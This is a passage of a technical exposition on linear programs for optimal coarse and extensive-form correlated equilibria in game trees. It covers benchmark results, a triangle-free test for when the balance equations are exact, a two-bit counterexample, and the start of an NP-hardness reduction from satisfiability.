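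With three or more players, ξ has one entry for each way to choose one sequence per player so that every two chosen sequences are relevant to each other. The number of entries is still polynomial in the size of the tree.

### The incentive inequalities

For a leaf z, let uᵢ(z) be player i's payoff, σᵢ(z) be player i's sequence on the path to z, and p(z) be the probability that chance makes all its moves on that path. Zhang and colleagues include p(z), while Farina and colleagues omit it, which makes no difference in games without chance moves. Let ξ(z) be the entry of ξ for the sequences that lead to z, and let ξᵢ(σ; z) be the same entry with player i's sequence replaced by σ.

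If everyone accepts, play ends at z with probability p(z)·ξ(z). If player i refuses before play and follows a strategy y instead, the probability is p(z)·ξᵢ(∅; z)·y(σᵢ(z)). The empty sequence appears because the plan drawn for player i no longer matters. The last two factors multiply because a player who refuses has seen nothing of the draw, so y is independent of it. A correlation plan is therefore an NFCCE if, for every player i and every sequence-form strategy y,

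Σ over all z of p(z)·uᵢ(z)·ξᵢ(∅; z)·y(σᵢ(z)) ≤ Σ over all z of p(z)·uᵢ(z)·ξ(z).

There is one such family of inequalities per player. In an EFCCE there is one per information set. Take an information set I of player i, and let σ(I) be the sequence that leads to it. A player who refuses at I has followed the mediator up to that point, so σ(I) takes the place of the empty sequence. Leaves that can't follow I contribute equally to both sides and cancel, which leaves

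Σ over z after I of p(z)·uᵢ(z)·ξᵢ(σ(I); z)·y(σᵢ(z)) ≤ Σ over z after I of p(z)·uᵢ(z)·ξ(z),

for every player i, every information set I and every continuation y from I on.

In the give-or-keep game, the NFCCE inequalities are

- Player 1: 4ξ(∅, Lh)·y(h) + 4ξ(∅, Lt)·y(t) + ξ(∅, R)·y(keep) ≤ 4ξ(h, Lh) + 4ξ(t, Lt) + ξ(keep, R)
- Player 2: 12ξ(give, ∅)·y(R) ≤ 12ξ(give, R)

For EFCCE, Player 2's inequality stays the same, because Player 2 has a single information set at the root. Player 1's splits in two:

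- After L: 4ξ(∅, Lh)·y(h) + 4ξ(∅, Lt)·y(t) ≤ 4ξ(h, Lh) + 4ξ(t, Lt)
- After R: ξ(∅, R)·y(keep) ≤ ξ(keep, R)

Adding the last two inequalities gives back the NFCCE inequality. In an NFCCE, a gain after L can make up for a loss after R, which an EFCCE doesn't allow.

EFCE needs one family of constraints for each sequence. If a is the move recommended at I, the sequence Ia replaces σ(I) on the left side, and the right side covers only the leaves that follow a. The left side still covers every leaf after I, because a player who disobeys will usually make a different move at I.

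The papers contain two misprints that matter when programming these inequalities. In their EFCE inequality, Farina and colleagues restrict the left side to leaves that follow the recommended move, although their proof that every EFCE is an EFCCE uses the correct range. In their incentive constraint, Zhang and colleagues print "min" over the deviations instead of "max", so the constraint requires only one deviation to be unprofitable. A program using either inequality as printed would accept the plan "R, then give" in the give-or-keep game and report a welfare of 12.

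### From the worst refusal to its dual

Each family contains infinitely many inequalities, one for every y. Since both sides are linear in y, checking the pure plans is enough, but there can still be too many. In the largest Sheriff game in the experiments, one player has about 740 trillion reduced plans.

It is also enough to check the most profitable refusal. Once ξ is fixed, finding it is a linear program over the player's sequences, like the one for the seller's best reply in the used-car game. Farina and colleagues write player i's gain from refusing as ξᵀAᵢy − bᵢᵀξ, where the matrix Aᵢ and the vector bᵢ contain only payoffs from the tree. The mediator wants a valid ξ that makes the largest gain as small as possible:

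minimise over ξ the maximum over i and y of (ξᵀAᵢy − bᵢᵀξ).

This expression is linear in ξ for fixed y and in y for fixed ξ, so its solution is a bilinear saddle point. Any ξ for which the maximum is at most zero is an NFCCE.

Farina and colleagues had earlier treated EFCE the same way in *Correlation in Extensive-Form Games*. They interpret the problem as a zero-sum game between the mediator, who chooses ξ, and a deviator, who chooses which player deviates, where, and how that player continues. For EFCE the value of this game is always 0, because the deviator can wait for a player's last move and then follow the recommendation anyway. A player who refuses in a coarse equilibrium hasn't seen the recommendation and can't copy it, so the value can be negative. Suppose two players each earn 1 if they choose the same of two actions and 0 otherwise. If the mediator flips a coin to choose the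 action for both, accepting earns a player 1 and refusing earns 1/2 on average, so refusing loses 1/2.

A single linear program can include both the maximum over players and the maximum over strategies. The deviator gives each player i a weight λᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, which introduces the nonlinear products λᵢ·y. Replacing each product with a new vector, whose entry for the empty sequence is λᵢ instead of 1, makes the program linear.

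The problem is still a minimum over a maximum, which a linear-programming solver can't handle, so we replace the inner maximum with its dual. The dual variables form a vector v with one entry for each of the player's information sets. Any feasible v gives an upper bound on what the player can earn by refusing, so it is enough to find one whose bound is no higher than the payoff from accepting. The inequalities are linear in v and ξ jointly, so the solver can find both at the same time.

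The complete program for NFCCE is to maximise welfare,

Σ over all z of p(z)·[u₁(z) + u₂(z)]·ξ(z),

subject to the following constraints:

1. For every player i, information set I and action a at I, vᵢ(I) is at least the sum of p(z)·uᵢ(z)·ξᵢ(∅; z) over the leaves where a is player i's last move, plus the sum of vᵢ(I′) over player i's next information sets I′ after a.
2. For every player i, the sum of vᵢ(I) over the information sets where player i may move first is at most the sum of p(z)·uᵢ(z)·ξ(z) over the leaves that come after a move by player i.
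3. ξ is a valid correlation plan, meaning that some distribution μ produces it.

The first constraint expresses the bottom-up calculation from the used-car example, except that the other players' behaviour is now also unknown. Here vᵢ(I) is what a player who has refused can still earn from I onward, multiplied by the probability that the other players and chance allow play to reach I. The published program also has a variable u for the largest gain from refusing and requires u ≤ 0. Minimising u instead of maximising welfare finds an equilibrium, but not necessarily one with high welfare.

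The objective can also be the probability of a particular outcome or any other linear function of ξ. A designer can add a constraint that sets a minimum for one player's payoff.

For EFCCE, each information set I where a player might refuse has its own set of values v, one for I and one for each information set the player might face later. The first constraint uses ξᵢ(σ(I); z) instead of ξᵢ(∅; z), and the second compares the value at I with the payoff from accepting there. For EFCE, each sequence has its own set of values.

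### How large the program is

All three programs can use the same vector ξ, so the difference in size comes from the triggers. These are the counts for the smallest Sheriff game, where the two players have 99 information sets and 284 non-empty sequences between them:

| | Triggers | Values v | Incentive inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NFCCE** | 2 | 99 | 286 |
| **EFCCE** | 99 | 260 | 848 |
| **EFCE** | 284 | 1,365 | 4,389 |

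The table counts only the information sets that a player can still reach after the trigger. The programs in Farina and colleagues' paper are larger because each trigger has a value for every information set of the player, including those the player can no longer reach.

The number of values grows linearly with the number of information sets for NFCCE, but it can grow quadratically for EFCCE. If a player makes 100 decisions in a row, the NFCCE program has 100 values for that player, while the EFCCE program has 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050. EFCE needs a separate set of these values for each action at the trigger, so with two actions per decision it has 10,100. All three counts are polynomial in the size of the tree.

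NFCE doesn't fit this scheme. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026) defines a player's gain from deviating for each pair of a recommended whole plan and an alternative plan. Even the smallest Sheriff game would need 4,393 triggers, one for each reduced plan. The entries of ξ would also be insufficient, because they don't record what the other player is likely to do given a particular whole plan.

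Therefore, only the third part of the program, the condition that ξ is valid, may need exponentially many constraints. Von Stengel and Forges proved that a polynomial number of balance equations is enough in two-player games without chance moves, so an optimal NFCCE, EFCCE or EFCE can be computed in polynomial time in these games.

### Solving the give-or-keep game

With the values v in place of y, the NFCCE program for the give-or-keep game is to maximise

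4ξ(h, Lh) + 4ξ(t, Lt) + 12ξ(give, R) + ξ(keep, R)

subject to

- v(L) ≥ 4ξ(∅, Lh) and v(L) ≥ 4ξ(∅, Lt), for the guesses h and t
- v(R) ≥ 0 and v(R) ≥ ξ(∅, R), for giving and keeping
- v(L) + v(R) ≤ 4ξ(h, Lh) + 4ξ(t, Lt) + ξ(keep, R)
- 12ξ(give, ∅) ≤ 12ξ(give, R), for Player 2
- ξ is a valid correlation plan

Player 2's inequality says that the mediator may put "give" into Player 1's plan only when it sends Player 2 to R.

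Let r = ξ(∅, R) and g = ξ(give, R). Eliminating v(L) and v(R) turns Player 1's constraint into g + 2r ≤ 2, and validity requires g − r ≤ 0. Welfare is at most 4 + 11g − 3r, which these two bounds limit to 28/3, as in the earlier argument. Adding 8/3 times the first bound to 25/3 times the second gives 11g − 3r ≤ 16/3, so 8/3 and 25/3 are the dual multipliers that prove the optimum. The correlation plan in the table above reaches 28/3, with v(L) = v(R) = 2/3.

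The multiplier 8/3 also means that if the mediator could let Player 1 gain a small amount ε by refusing, welfare would rise by 8ε/3. Solvers allow small violations of the constraints, so a violation of 0.01 for Player 1 would make the reported welfare about 0.027 too high.

For EFCCE, Player 1's constraint separates into

- v(L) ≤ 4ξ(h, Lh) + 4ξ(t, Lt)
- v(R) ≤ ξ(keep, R)

Since v(R) ≥ ξ(∅, R), the second requires ξ(keep, R) ≥ ξ(∅, R), so ξ(give, R) = 0. Welfare is then at most 4 − 3r, so the EFCCE optimum is 4, at r = 0.

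### Three test games

Farina and colleagues tested the programs on three games, each with two players and no chance moves. They used the commercial solver Gurobi 8.1.1 on a machine with 64 cores and 512 GB of memory.

Sheriff is a simplified version of the board game *Sheriff of Nottingham*. The Smuggler secretly loads between zero and n illegal items. In each of a fixed number of rounds, the Smuggler then offers a bribe between 0 and b, and the Sheriff says yes or no. Only the last round affects the payoffs. If the Sheriff says yes, the Smuggler earns 5 per item minus the bribe, and the Sheriff keeps the bribe. If the Sheriff says no, the Sheriff inspects the cargo. The Smuggler then pays the Sheriff 1 per item found, or the Sheriff pays the Smuggler 1 if the cargo is empty. These payments only move money between the players, so welfare is 5 times the expected number of items that get through.

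In Battleship, each player secretly places one ship of length 1 on their own grid, and the players then take turns firing. A player receives 1 for sinking the other ship and −2 for losing their own. The game ends when a ship sinks or the rounds run out.

Goofspiel is a bidding game. Each player holds cards numbered 1 to n, and prizes numbered 1 to n come up in increasing order. Both players secretly bid a card for each prize. The higher card wins the prize, and if the cards tie, the prize is discarded.

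| Game | Relevant pairs | NFCCE time | EFCCE time | EFCE time | Welfare (NFCCE, EFCCE, EFCE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheriff, n = 10, b = 2, 2 rounds | 3,717 | 105 ms | 250 ms | 311 ms | 13.64, 9.565, 9.078 |
| Sheriff, n = 10, b = 2, 3 rounds | 33,633 | 1.03 s | 1.38 s | 2.14 s | 13.64, 10, 10 |
| Sheriff, n = 20, b = 7, 4 rounds | 52.8 million | 6 h 32 min | 11 h 59 min | Out of memory | 38.10, 35, unknown |
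| Battleship, 3 × 2 grid, 2 rounds | 264,541 | 6.68 s | 2.67 s | 3.18 s | 0, −0.317, −0.317 |
| Battleship, 3 × 2 grid, 4 rounds | 26.4 million | 25 min 49 s | 1 h 3 min | 2 h 57 min | 0, −0.489, −0.489 |
| Goofspiel, n = 4 | 17,930 | 222 ms | 378 ms | 444 ms | 10, 10, 10 |
| Goofspiel, n = 6 | 6.97 million | 14 min 1 s | 42 min 26 s | 1 h 11 min | 21, 21, 21 |

The Battleship values come from Zhang and colleagues, who solved the same games again in 2022. The earlier paper's values are four times as large. Its value for the two-round game in the table, −1.270, can't be right, because a sunk ship changes welfare by 1 − 2 = −1 and at most one ship sinks. For the smallest Sheriff game, the new calculation gave the same three values as the earlier paper.

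### Run times

The NFCCE program was usually the fastest and the EFCE program the slowest, as expected from their sizes. In one Sheriff game with 13 million relevant pairs, NFCCE took 13 minutes, EFCCE an hour and a half, and EFCE almost six and a half hours. But in the two-round Battleship game in the table, the NFCCE program took more than twice as long as either of the others.

The improvement over earlier work was much larger. Previously, the only polynomial-time approach to optimal NFCCE was a column-generation method by Celli and colleagues, which adds plans to the program one at a time. Farina and colleagues implemented two versions of it, one with a polynomial-time guarantee and one without. In the smallest Sheriff game, the version without the guarantee took 42.63 seconds, about 400 times as long as the new program, and the version with it took more than six minutes. With a third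 round of bargaining, the version with the guarantee took almost 13 hours and the other didn't finish within a day, while the new program took about one second.

Farina and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the new program having variables only for relevant sequence pairs. In the older method, the number of variables grows with the number of all sequence pairs.

### Where the welfare comes from

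A reader can check the NFCCE value of 13.64 in the smallest Sheriff game by hand. Let the mediator load ten items with probability 3/11 and none with probability 8/11. It also draws a random passcode of 0, 1 or 2, which the Smuggler must offer as the first bribe. The second bribe is always 2. The Sheriff accepts it if the first bribe matched the passcode and inspects otherwise.

The Sheriff earns 2 by accepting the plan. Refusing it and always inspecting also earns 3/11 · 10 − 8/11 · 1 = 2, and the bribes contain no information about the cargo that would help the Sheriff do better. The Smuggler earns 3/11 · 50 − 2, or about 11.64, on average by accepting. A Smuggler who refuses does best by loading ten items, guessing the passcode and offering 2, which earns 48 with probability 1/3 and −10 otherwise, or about 9.33 on average. Neither player gains by refusing, so this is an NFCCE, and its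 welfare is 150/11, or about 13.64.

No NFCCE achieves higher welfare. Let N be the expected number of items that get through. The bribe is worth at most 2 to the Sheriff in the draws where he is meant to take it. Inspecting in those draws would earn him N in expectation from the goods and lose him 1 whenever the cargo was empty. A cargo holds at most ten items, so it is loaded with probability at least N/10 and empty with probability at most 1 − N/10. The Sheriff therefore accepts the plan only if N − (1 − N/10) ≤ 2, so N is at most 30/11 and welfare is at most 150/11.

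The plan fails as an EFCCE because a Smuggler who has loaded nothing has to pay a bribe of 2 for no benefit. At that point the Smuggler does better to refuse, offer the wrong bribe and collect 1 after the inspection. This isn't possible in an NFCCE, where the Smuggler has already promised to pay.

With three rounds, the optimal welfare is 10 under both EFCCE and EFCE. The Smuggler gets 8 and the Sheriff 2, which corresponds to a bribe of 2 and an average of two items getting through. *Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* explains why extra rounds help. The early bribes serve as a passcode that the mediator reveals only to a Smuggler who has followed the recommendations. With two rounds, a cheating Smuggler guesses the passcode with probability 1/3, and with three rounds there are nine possible codes. Among the games for which Farina and colleagues could compute both values, only the smallest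 Sheriff game has different optimal welfare under EFCCE and EFCE.

In Battleship, the best NFCCE has a welfare of 0, so no ship ever sinks. EFCCE and EFCE again share the same optimum, but some ships sink. The earlier paper examines a board with three squares and two shots per player. Both ships survive with probability 1/9 in the best Nash equilibrium and 5/18 in the best EFCE, because the mediator often tells players to miss on purpose. A player who fires elsewhere and misses can expect the mediator to tell the opponent to fire at the square it had recommended for that player's ship. The penalty for losing a ship is twice the reward for sinking one, so this threat often deters players from disobeying.

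In Goofspiel, all three values equal the sum of the prizes (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 with four cards, and 21 with six). To reach that sum, the mediator only has to prevent ties, which is possible even with an EFCE. But in the three-card game, EFCCE allows some divisions of the prizes that EFCE doesn't, so a designer who favours one player could still prefer one concept to the other.

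## Checking whether the game belongs to an easy class

The remaining obstacle is the condition that ξ is a valid correlation plan. In some two-player games, a short list of equations describes this condition exactly, and a solver can then find the best NFCCE, EFCCE and EFCE in polynomial time. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games* (Farina and Sandholm, 2020) gives a test for such games that depends only on the information sets, not the payoffs.

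### The balance equations

In the sequence form, the probability that reaches an information set is divided among the actions there. Von Stengel and Forges apply the same rule to pairs of sequences. Let v be a vector with one non-negative entry for each relevant pair. The balance equations are

- v(∅, ∅) = 1
- for every information set I of Player 1 and every sequence σ₂ relevant to I, the sum of v(Ia, σ₂) over the actions a at I equals v(σ(I), σ₂)
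- for every information set J of Player 2 and every sequence σ₁ relevant to J, the sum of v(σ₁, Jb) over the actions b at J equals v(σ₁, σ(J))

As before, σ(I) is the sequence that leads to I. A sequence of the other player is relevant to I if it forms a relevant pair with the sequences that end at I. The vectors that satisfy all these conditions form the von Stengel-Forges polytope, a bounded region defined by linear equations and inequalities. *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games* (2020) describes the equations as "interlaced sequence-form constraints".

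The give-or-keep game has 14 of these equations. Each of Player 1's two information sets has one equation for each of Player 2's four sequences, Player 2's single information set has one for each of Player 1's five sequences, and the last equation sets v(∅, ∅) to 1. The equations include the column sums noted earlier, such as the entries for h and t adding up to the entry for ∅. If every information set offers at least two actions, there are never more equations than entries, so the smallest Sheriff game has at most 3,717 equations.

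Every valid correlation plan satisfies the equations. If the plan drawn for Player 1 contains σ(I), it also contains exactly one action at I, so the probability of drawing σ(I) together with σ₂ equals the sum, over the actions at I, of the probabilities of drawing σ(I) followed by that action together with σ₂. The polytope therefore contains all the valid plans, but it may also contain vectors that are not valid plans.

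### Why the equations are exact without chance moves

A vector v is valid if some way of drawing plans at random reproduces all its entries. In the give-or-keep game, we can draw Player 2's move first, with probabilities v(∅, Lh), v(∅, Lt) and v(∅, R). If the result is R, we put h into Player 1's plan with probability v(h, R)/v(∅, R) and, in a separate draw, put "give" into the plan with probability v(give, R)/v(∅, R). We do the same after Lh and Lt.

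This reproduces every entry that pairs a move of Player 1 with a move of Player 2, and the remaining entries are sums of those. How often h and "give" occur in the same plan doesn't matter, because v has no entry for it.

The order of the draws matters. If we drew the seller's opening moves before the buyer's answer in the used-car game, we could split v(K, ∅) and v(O, ∅) so that the buyer always buys, and v(k, ∅) and v(o, ∅) so that the buyer always refuses. But the buyer has only one information set, so they can't buy with probability 1 and 0 at the same time. Drawing the buyer's answer first prevents this conflict.

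In a game without chance moves, a safe order always exists. For any pair of sequences σ₁ and σ₂, the information sets that can come next are those of Player 1 with σ(I) = σ₁ and those of Player 2 with σ(I) = σ₂, where σ(I) is the parent sequence of I. We link an information set of Player 1 to one of Player 2 if some path passes through both.

Suppose two of these links, I–J and I′–J′, had no information set in common. Take one path through I and J and another through I′ and J′, and consider the node where they separate. No path can pass through both I and I′, since the later one would then have a longer parent sequence, and the same holds for J and J′. The paths must therefore separate before they reach any of the four information sets. Player 1 can't move at the node where they separate, because I and I′ would then have different parent sequences, and Player 2 can't move there because J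 and J′ would. Chance can't move there either, since this game has no chance moves, so the two links must share an information set.

All the links for a given σ₁ and σ₂ therefore share one information set. We draw the action there first, then the actions at the information sets linked to it, and continue down the tree. This result is from von Stengel and Forges (2008), and *Efficient Regret Minimization Algorithm for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (2019) restates it. Farina and Sandholm credit the 2019 paper with the step-by-step construction, which they extend to games with chance moves.

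### Triangle-free games

Chance moves make separate links possible, but these do no harm unless a third link connects them. Farina and Sandholm call a two-player game triangle-free if it never contains

- two different information sets I₁ and I₂ of Player 1 with the same parent sequence, and
- two different information sets J₁ and J₂ of Player 2 with the same parent sequence,

such that I₁ has a link to J₁, I₂ has a link to J₂, and I₁ also has a link to J₂. Despite the name, the forbidden pattern is a chain of four information sets, J₁–I₁–J₂–I₂. Without such chains, the links for any pair of sequences form separate stars, each with one information set at the centre and the others attached only to it.

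Farina and Sandholm's proof that the balance equations are exact in triangle-free games starts by filling in the vector, beginning with v(∅, ∅) = 1. For each star, the procedure splits an entry it has already filled in among the actions at the centre, in any non-negative proportions. It then continues down the tree from each of those actions, and finds the entries for the outer information sets partly by adding up entries it already has. The procedure doesn't use some of the balance equations, but they still hold. In the give-or-keep game, for example, it doesn't directly impose v(give, ∅) + v(keep, ∅) = 1. Each of these two entries is a sum over Player 2's three moves, and together they add up to v(∅, Lh) + v(∅, Lt) + v(∅, R), which is 1.

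At each corner of the polytope, every split gives the whole entry to a single action, so all the entries are 0 or 1. A vector of zeros and ones that satisfies the equations describes one pure plan for each player. The entries v(σ₁, ∅) show which moves are in Player 1's plan, the entries v(∅, σ₂) do the same for Player 2, and v(σ₁, σ₂) is always their product. Every point of a polytope is a weighted average of its corners, so every v that satisfies the equations is a weighted average of pairs of pure plans. The weights are the distribution that the mediator needs.

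Farina and Sandholm also prove a converse for two-player games with perfect recall. If the balance equations are exact, then every corner consists of zeros and ones. So if even one corner has a fractional entry, the equations allow invalid vectors.

The linear programs for all three concepts carry over to triangle-free games, provided that they include the chance probabilities p(z).

### Public chance moves

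Chance moves are public if both players observe every outcome, as with dice rolled on the table or a card turned face up. Every two-player game with public chance moves is triangle-free. Suppose the links I₁–J₁ and I₂–J₂ have no information set in common. By the argument above, the paths through them separate at a chance move. Both players see its outcome, so every node in I₁ follows one outcome and every node in J₂ follows another. No path passes through both I₁ and J₂, so the third link, I₁–J₂, cannot exist.

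Moves that players hide from each other don't make the equations inexact, because whoever made the move knows what it was. Zhang and colleagues introduced a ride-sharing benchmark in which two drivers compete to serve requests across a road network. If the drivers in such a game hid their routes from each other, the equations would still be exact, provided the requests were fixed in advance or announced to both. If chance instead gave each driver a private list of requests, the game could contain triangles.

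Farina and Sandholm tested their construction on a version of Goofspiel in which the prize deck is shuffled and both players see the top card before they bid. With three cards, the game has about 430 information sets and 1,100 links, and the construction took 2 milliseconds. With five cards, it has 1.2 million information sets, 11 million links and 36 million relevant pairs, and the construction took 44 seconds. The linear program was still hard to solve at that size. Gurobi needed about 200 GB of memory and 90 minutes of preparation before its first iteration, even though the task was only to find an EFCE, not the best one.

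A modeller could also draw the whole shuffle as one chance move at the root. The players would not see its outcome at that point, so the move would no longer be public in the formal sense. Zhang and colleagues' definition, for instance, requires that no two nodes in the same public state (a set of nodes for which it is common knowledge whether play has reached the set) separate at a chance move. But the links and parent sequences would not change, so the game would still be triangle-free.

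### Running the test

Two-player games with no chance moves, or only public ones, need no further check. For any other two-player game, the procedure is as follows:

1. Go through every path from the root to a leaf and list each pair consisting of an information set of Player 1 and an information set of Player 2 on that path. Delete duplicates.
2. Label each pair with the parent sequences of its two information sets, and group the pairs that have the same label.
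3. Within each group, count how many pairs contain each information set.
4. Look for a pair in which both information sets have a count of at least 2. If there is one, the game contains a triangle. If there is none in any group, the balance equations are exact.

The work grows in proportion to the number of paths and the number of pairs on each, so it is small compared with solving the linear program. These are the results for three games with private chance moves, using the group in which both parent sequences are empty:

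| Game | Counts in the group | Triangle? |
|---|---|---|
| Used car | Buyer 2; each of the seller's opening decisions 1 | No |
| Hiring | Strong 2, weak 2; eager letter 2, generic letter 2 | Yes |
| Poker with one private card each from a deck of three | At least 2 for each player's first decision with each card | Yes |

The used-car game is triangle-free, even though only the seller learns the car's condition, because a triangle needs two information sets from each player and the buyer has only one. Farina and Sandholm use a similar game to show that the triangle-free class is larger than the public-chance class.

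In the hiring game, an applicant of either type can send either letter, so each of the applicant's information sets is linked to each of the company's. Poker fails the check because a player with a king may face a queen or a jack, and a player with a queen may face a king or a jack.

Zhang and colleagues leave out the condition on parent sequences when they restate the definition in 2025. A program that followed this version would find triangles in Sheriff, where one path passes through two bribe decisions and two replies. But Sheriff has no chance moves, and the equations are exact for it.

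### Two private bits

The simplest kind of failure occurs in what physicists call the CHSH game. Chance deals a private bit x to Player 1 and y to Player 2, with all four deals equally likely. Each player then picks a bit without seeing what the other was dealt or chose. Both get 1 if the exclusive-or of their choices equals xy, meaning that their choices differ after the deal (1, 1) and match after any other deal. Otherwise both get 0.

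Each player has two information sets, one for each bit they may receive. All four have an empty parent sequence, and each has a link to both of the other player's, so every count is 2 and the game contains a triangle. The following vector satisfies all 21 balance equations:

| Player 1's sequence | ∅ | y = 0, pick 0 | y = 0, pick 1 | y = 1, pick 0 | y = 1, pick 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **∅** | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
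| **x = 0, pick 0** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **x = 0, pick 1** | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **x = 1, pick 0** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **x = 1, pick 1** | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

In the last column, for instance, the entries for x = 0 are 0 and 1/2, the entries for x = 1 are 1/2 and 0, and each pair adds up to the 1/2 at the top.

According to this vector, the players win after every deal. Their choices match whenever x or y is 0 and differ when both are 1. Each deal contributes 1/4 · (1/2 + 1/2) = 1/4 to each player's payoff, so each has an expected payoff of 1 and welfare is 2. The incentive inequalities for NFCCE, EFCCE and EFCE all hold because nobody can earn more than 1. The linear program therefore has an optimum of 2 for all three concepts.

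No mediator can achieve this by drawing plans. Let a₀ and a₁ be the choices in Player 1's plan for x = 0 and x = 1, and let b₀ and b₁ be Player 2's for y = 0 and y = 1. To win after all four deals, the plans would need

- a₀ = b₀
- a₀ = b₁
- a₁ = b₀
- a₁ ≠ b₁

The first three conditions make all four choices equal, which contradicts the last, so every pair of pure plans loses after at least one deal. A random mixture of such pairs wins at most three deals in four on average, so welfare is at most 2 · 3/4 = 1.5.

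Always picking 0 reaches this bound, since it loses only after the deal (1, 1). It is also a Nash equilibrium. Player 1 always wins when x = 0 and wins half the time when x = 1, and switching when x = 1 would still win half the time. The same is true for Player 2. The true optimum is therefore 1.5 for all three concepts.

The balance equations do not rule out the contradiction because each entry of v involves at most one choice by each player. Each of the four conditions can hold on its own, and the equations do not require a single pair of plans to satisfy all four.

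The vector is also a corner of the polytope. Suppose we keep its zeros and let t be the entry for "x = 0, pick 0" and "y = 0, pick 0". The equations then make every other positive entry that pairs two moves equal to t or 1 − t. One of these entries must equal both, so t = 1/2, and no other vector with these zeros satisfies the equations. By Farina and Sandholm's converse, this fractional corner proves that the equations aren't exact.

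A mediator who saw both bits could produce the numbers in the table. It would flip a coin to choose Player 1's move, then recommend the same move to Player 2 unless both bits were 1, when it would recommend the opposite. Each player would see only a fair coin flip and learn nothing about the other's bit. But Player 2's recommendation would depend on x, which Player 2 doesn't know, and all three concepts require the mediator to fix one recommendation for each information set. Zhang and colleagues compare this mediator to a player who must forget what it has observed about the others. A mediator that does see both bits belongs to a different model, in which a welfare of 2 is possible.

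### Using the relaxed answer as an upper bound

Replacing the validity condition with the balance equations gives a relaxation, a program that accepts every equilibrium and possibly some invalid vectors. Its maximum is at least the true optimum and can be higher. In the two-bit game, it is a third too high. When the goal is to minimise welfare, as when a regulator looks for the worst equilibrium, the relaxation gives a lower bound instead.

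The relaxed optimum is a useful upper bound on equilibrium welfare even when the vector that attains it is invalid. No equilibrium can reach a welfare target above this bound, and any equilibrium whose welfare equals it is optimal.

The hiring game is an example. Its information sets have the same links as those in the two-bit game, so the invalid vector also satisfies its balance equations once we relabel the moves. But welfare is at most 14 when the applicant is strong and always 6 when the applicant is weak, so even the relaxed program's value can't exceed (14 + 6)/2 = 10. The mediator's scheme described earlier is an EFCE with welfare 10, so its distribution is an optimal EFCE, EFCCE and NFCCE.

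The equations can be exact even when the game has a triangle. Suppose chance never deals (1, 1) in the two-bit game, and the other three deals are equally likely. The remaining links form the chain (y = 1)–(x = 0)–(y = 0)–(x = 1), which counts as a triangle. But we can still reproduce any vector that satisfies the equations by drawing a₀ first, then b₀ and b₁ separately given a₀, and finally a₁ given b₀. Passing the test therefore guarantees that the relaxed answer is exact, but the answer may also be exact for a game that fails.

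If the game fails the test, a designer can still solve the relaxed program and look for an equilibrium with the same value. If there isn't one, or the designer can't find it, computing the optimum requires one of the slower methods for general games, because the problem is NP-hard once chance moves can be private.

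## What cannot be computed quickly

NP-hardness means that a polynomial-time method for finding the best NFCCE or EFCCE would also give one for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Finding any NFCCE or EFCCE, regardless of its welfare, still takes only polynomial time in every game.

### Finding any equilibrium

In 2008, Huang and von Stengel published a polynomial-time algorithm that finds an EFCE for any number of players, with or without chance moves. Every EFCE is also an EFCCE and an NFCCE, so the same algorithm finds one of each.

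The idea is simplest for NFCCE. In the zero-sum game between the mediator and the deviator, if the deviator must first announce how each player would play after refusing, the mediator can respond by having each player follow that strategy independently of the others. Refusing then changes nothing, so the deviator gains 0. In the give-or-keep game, if the deviator announces "guess h, then keep" for Player 1 and "R" for Player 2, the mediator recommends those moves.

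For any mixture of refusals, the mediator can therefore choose a distribution against which that mixture is not profitable. By duality, there is a single distribution against which no refusal is profitable, and this distribution is an NFCCE.

To find an equilibrium, the algorithm searches for a mixture of refusals that gains against every joint plan, although no such mixture exists. It uses the ellipsoid method, which encloses the possible solutions in an ellipsoid, tests the centre, and cuts away the part that can't contain a solution. The mediator's reply to each tested mixture determines where to cut. After polynomially many cuts, the ellipsoid is too small to contain a solution, and solving a small linear program gives a way to mix the collected replies into an equilibrium.

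Papadimitriou and Roughgarden devised this method for one-shot games with many players and called it "ellipsoid against hope". According to *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026), the method requires expected payoffs to be easy to compute when the players randomise independently, and game trees meet this condition. It also requires each player to have only polynomially many pure strategies, but players in a game tree usually have more. Huang and von Stengel avoid this second requirement by describing deviations through information sets and sequences instead of whole pure strategies.

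Celli, Marchesi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning to Correlate in Multi-Player General-Sum Sequential Games* that the method has little practical use because the ellipsoid method is slow. The method also gives no control over welfare. If the equilibrium had to reach a welfare target, the mediator's replies would have to achieve high welfare as well as deter refusals, and even finding the joint plan with the highest welfare can be hard.

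### Satisfiability as a game

Celli and colleagues prove this hardness for NFCCE in *Computing Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Sequential Games*, using a construction from von Stengel and Forges. The construction starts from a logical formula made of clauses, each of which is a list of literals (variables or their negations) joined by "or". The satisfiability problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause true. It is NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose "yes" answers have short proofs that are quick to check. Whether such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP question.

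The formula becomes a game for two players:

1. Chance picks a clause, each with equal probability, and shows it to Player 1.
2. Player 1 picks a literal from the clause.
3. Player 2 learns which variable the literal contains, but not the clause or whether the variable is negated, and answers "true" or "false".
4. Both players get 1 if the answer makes the literal true, and 0 otherwise.

A pure plan for Player 2 assigns a truth value to every variable, and a pure plan for Player 1 picks one literal from every clause. The tree has two leaves for each literal in the formula, so it is about as large as the formula.

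Take the three clauses "not x", "x or y" and "x or not y". No choice of truth values makes all of them true:

| x | y | not x | x or y | x or not y | Clauses true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| True | False | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| False | True | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| False | False | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |

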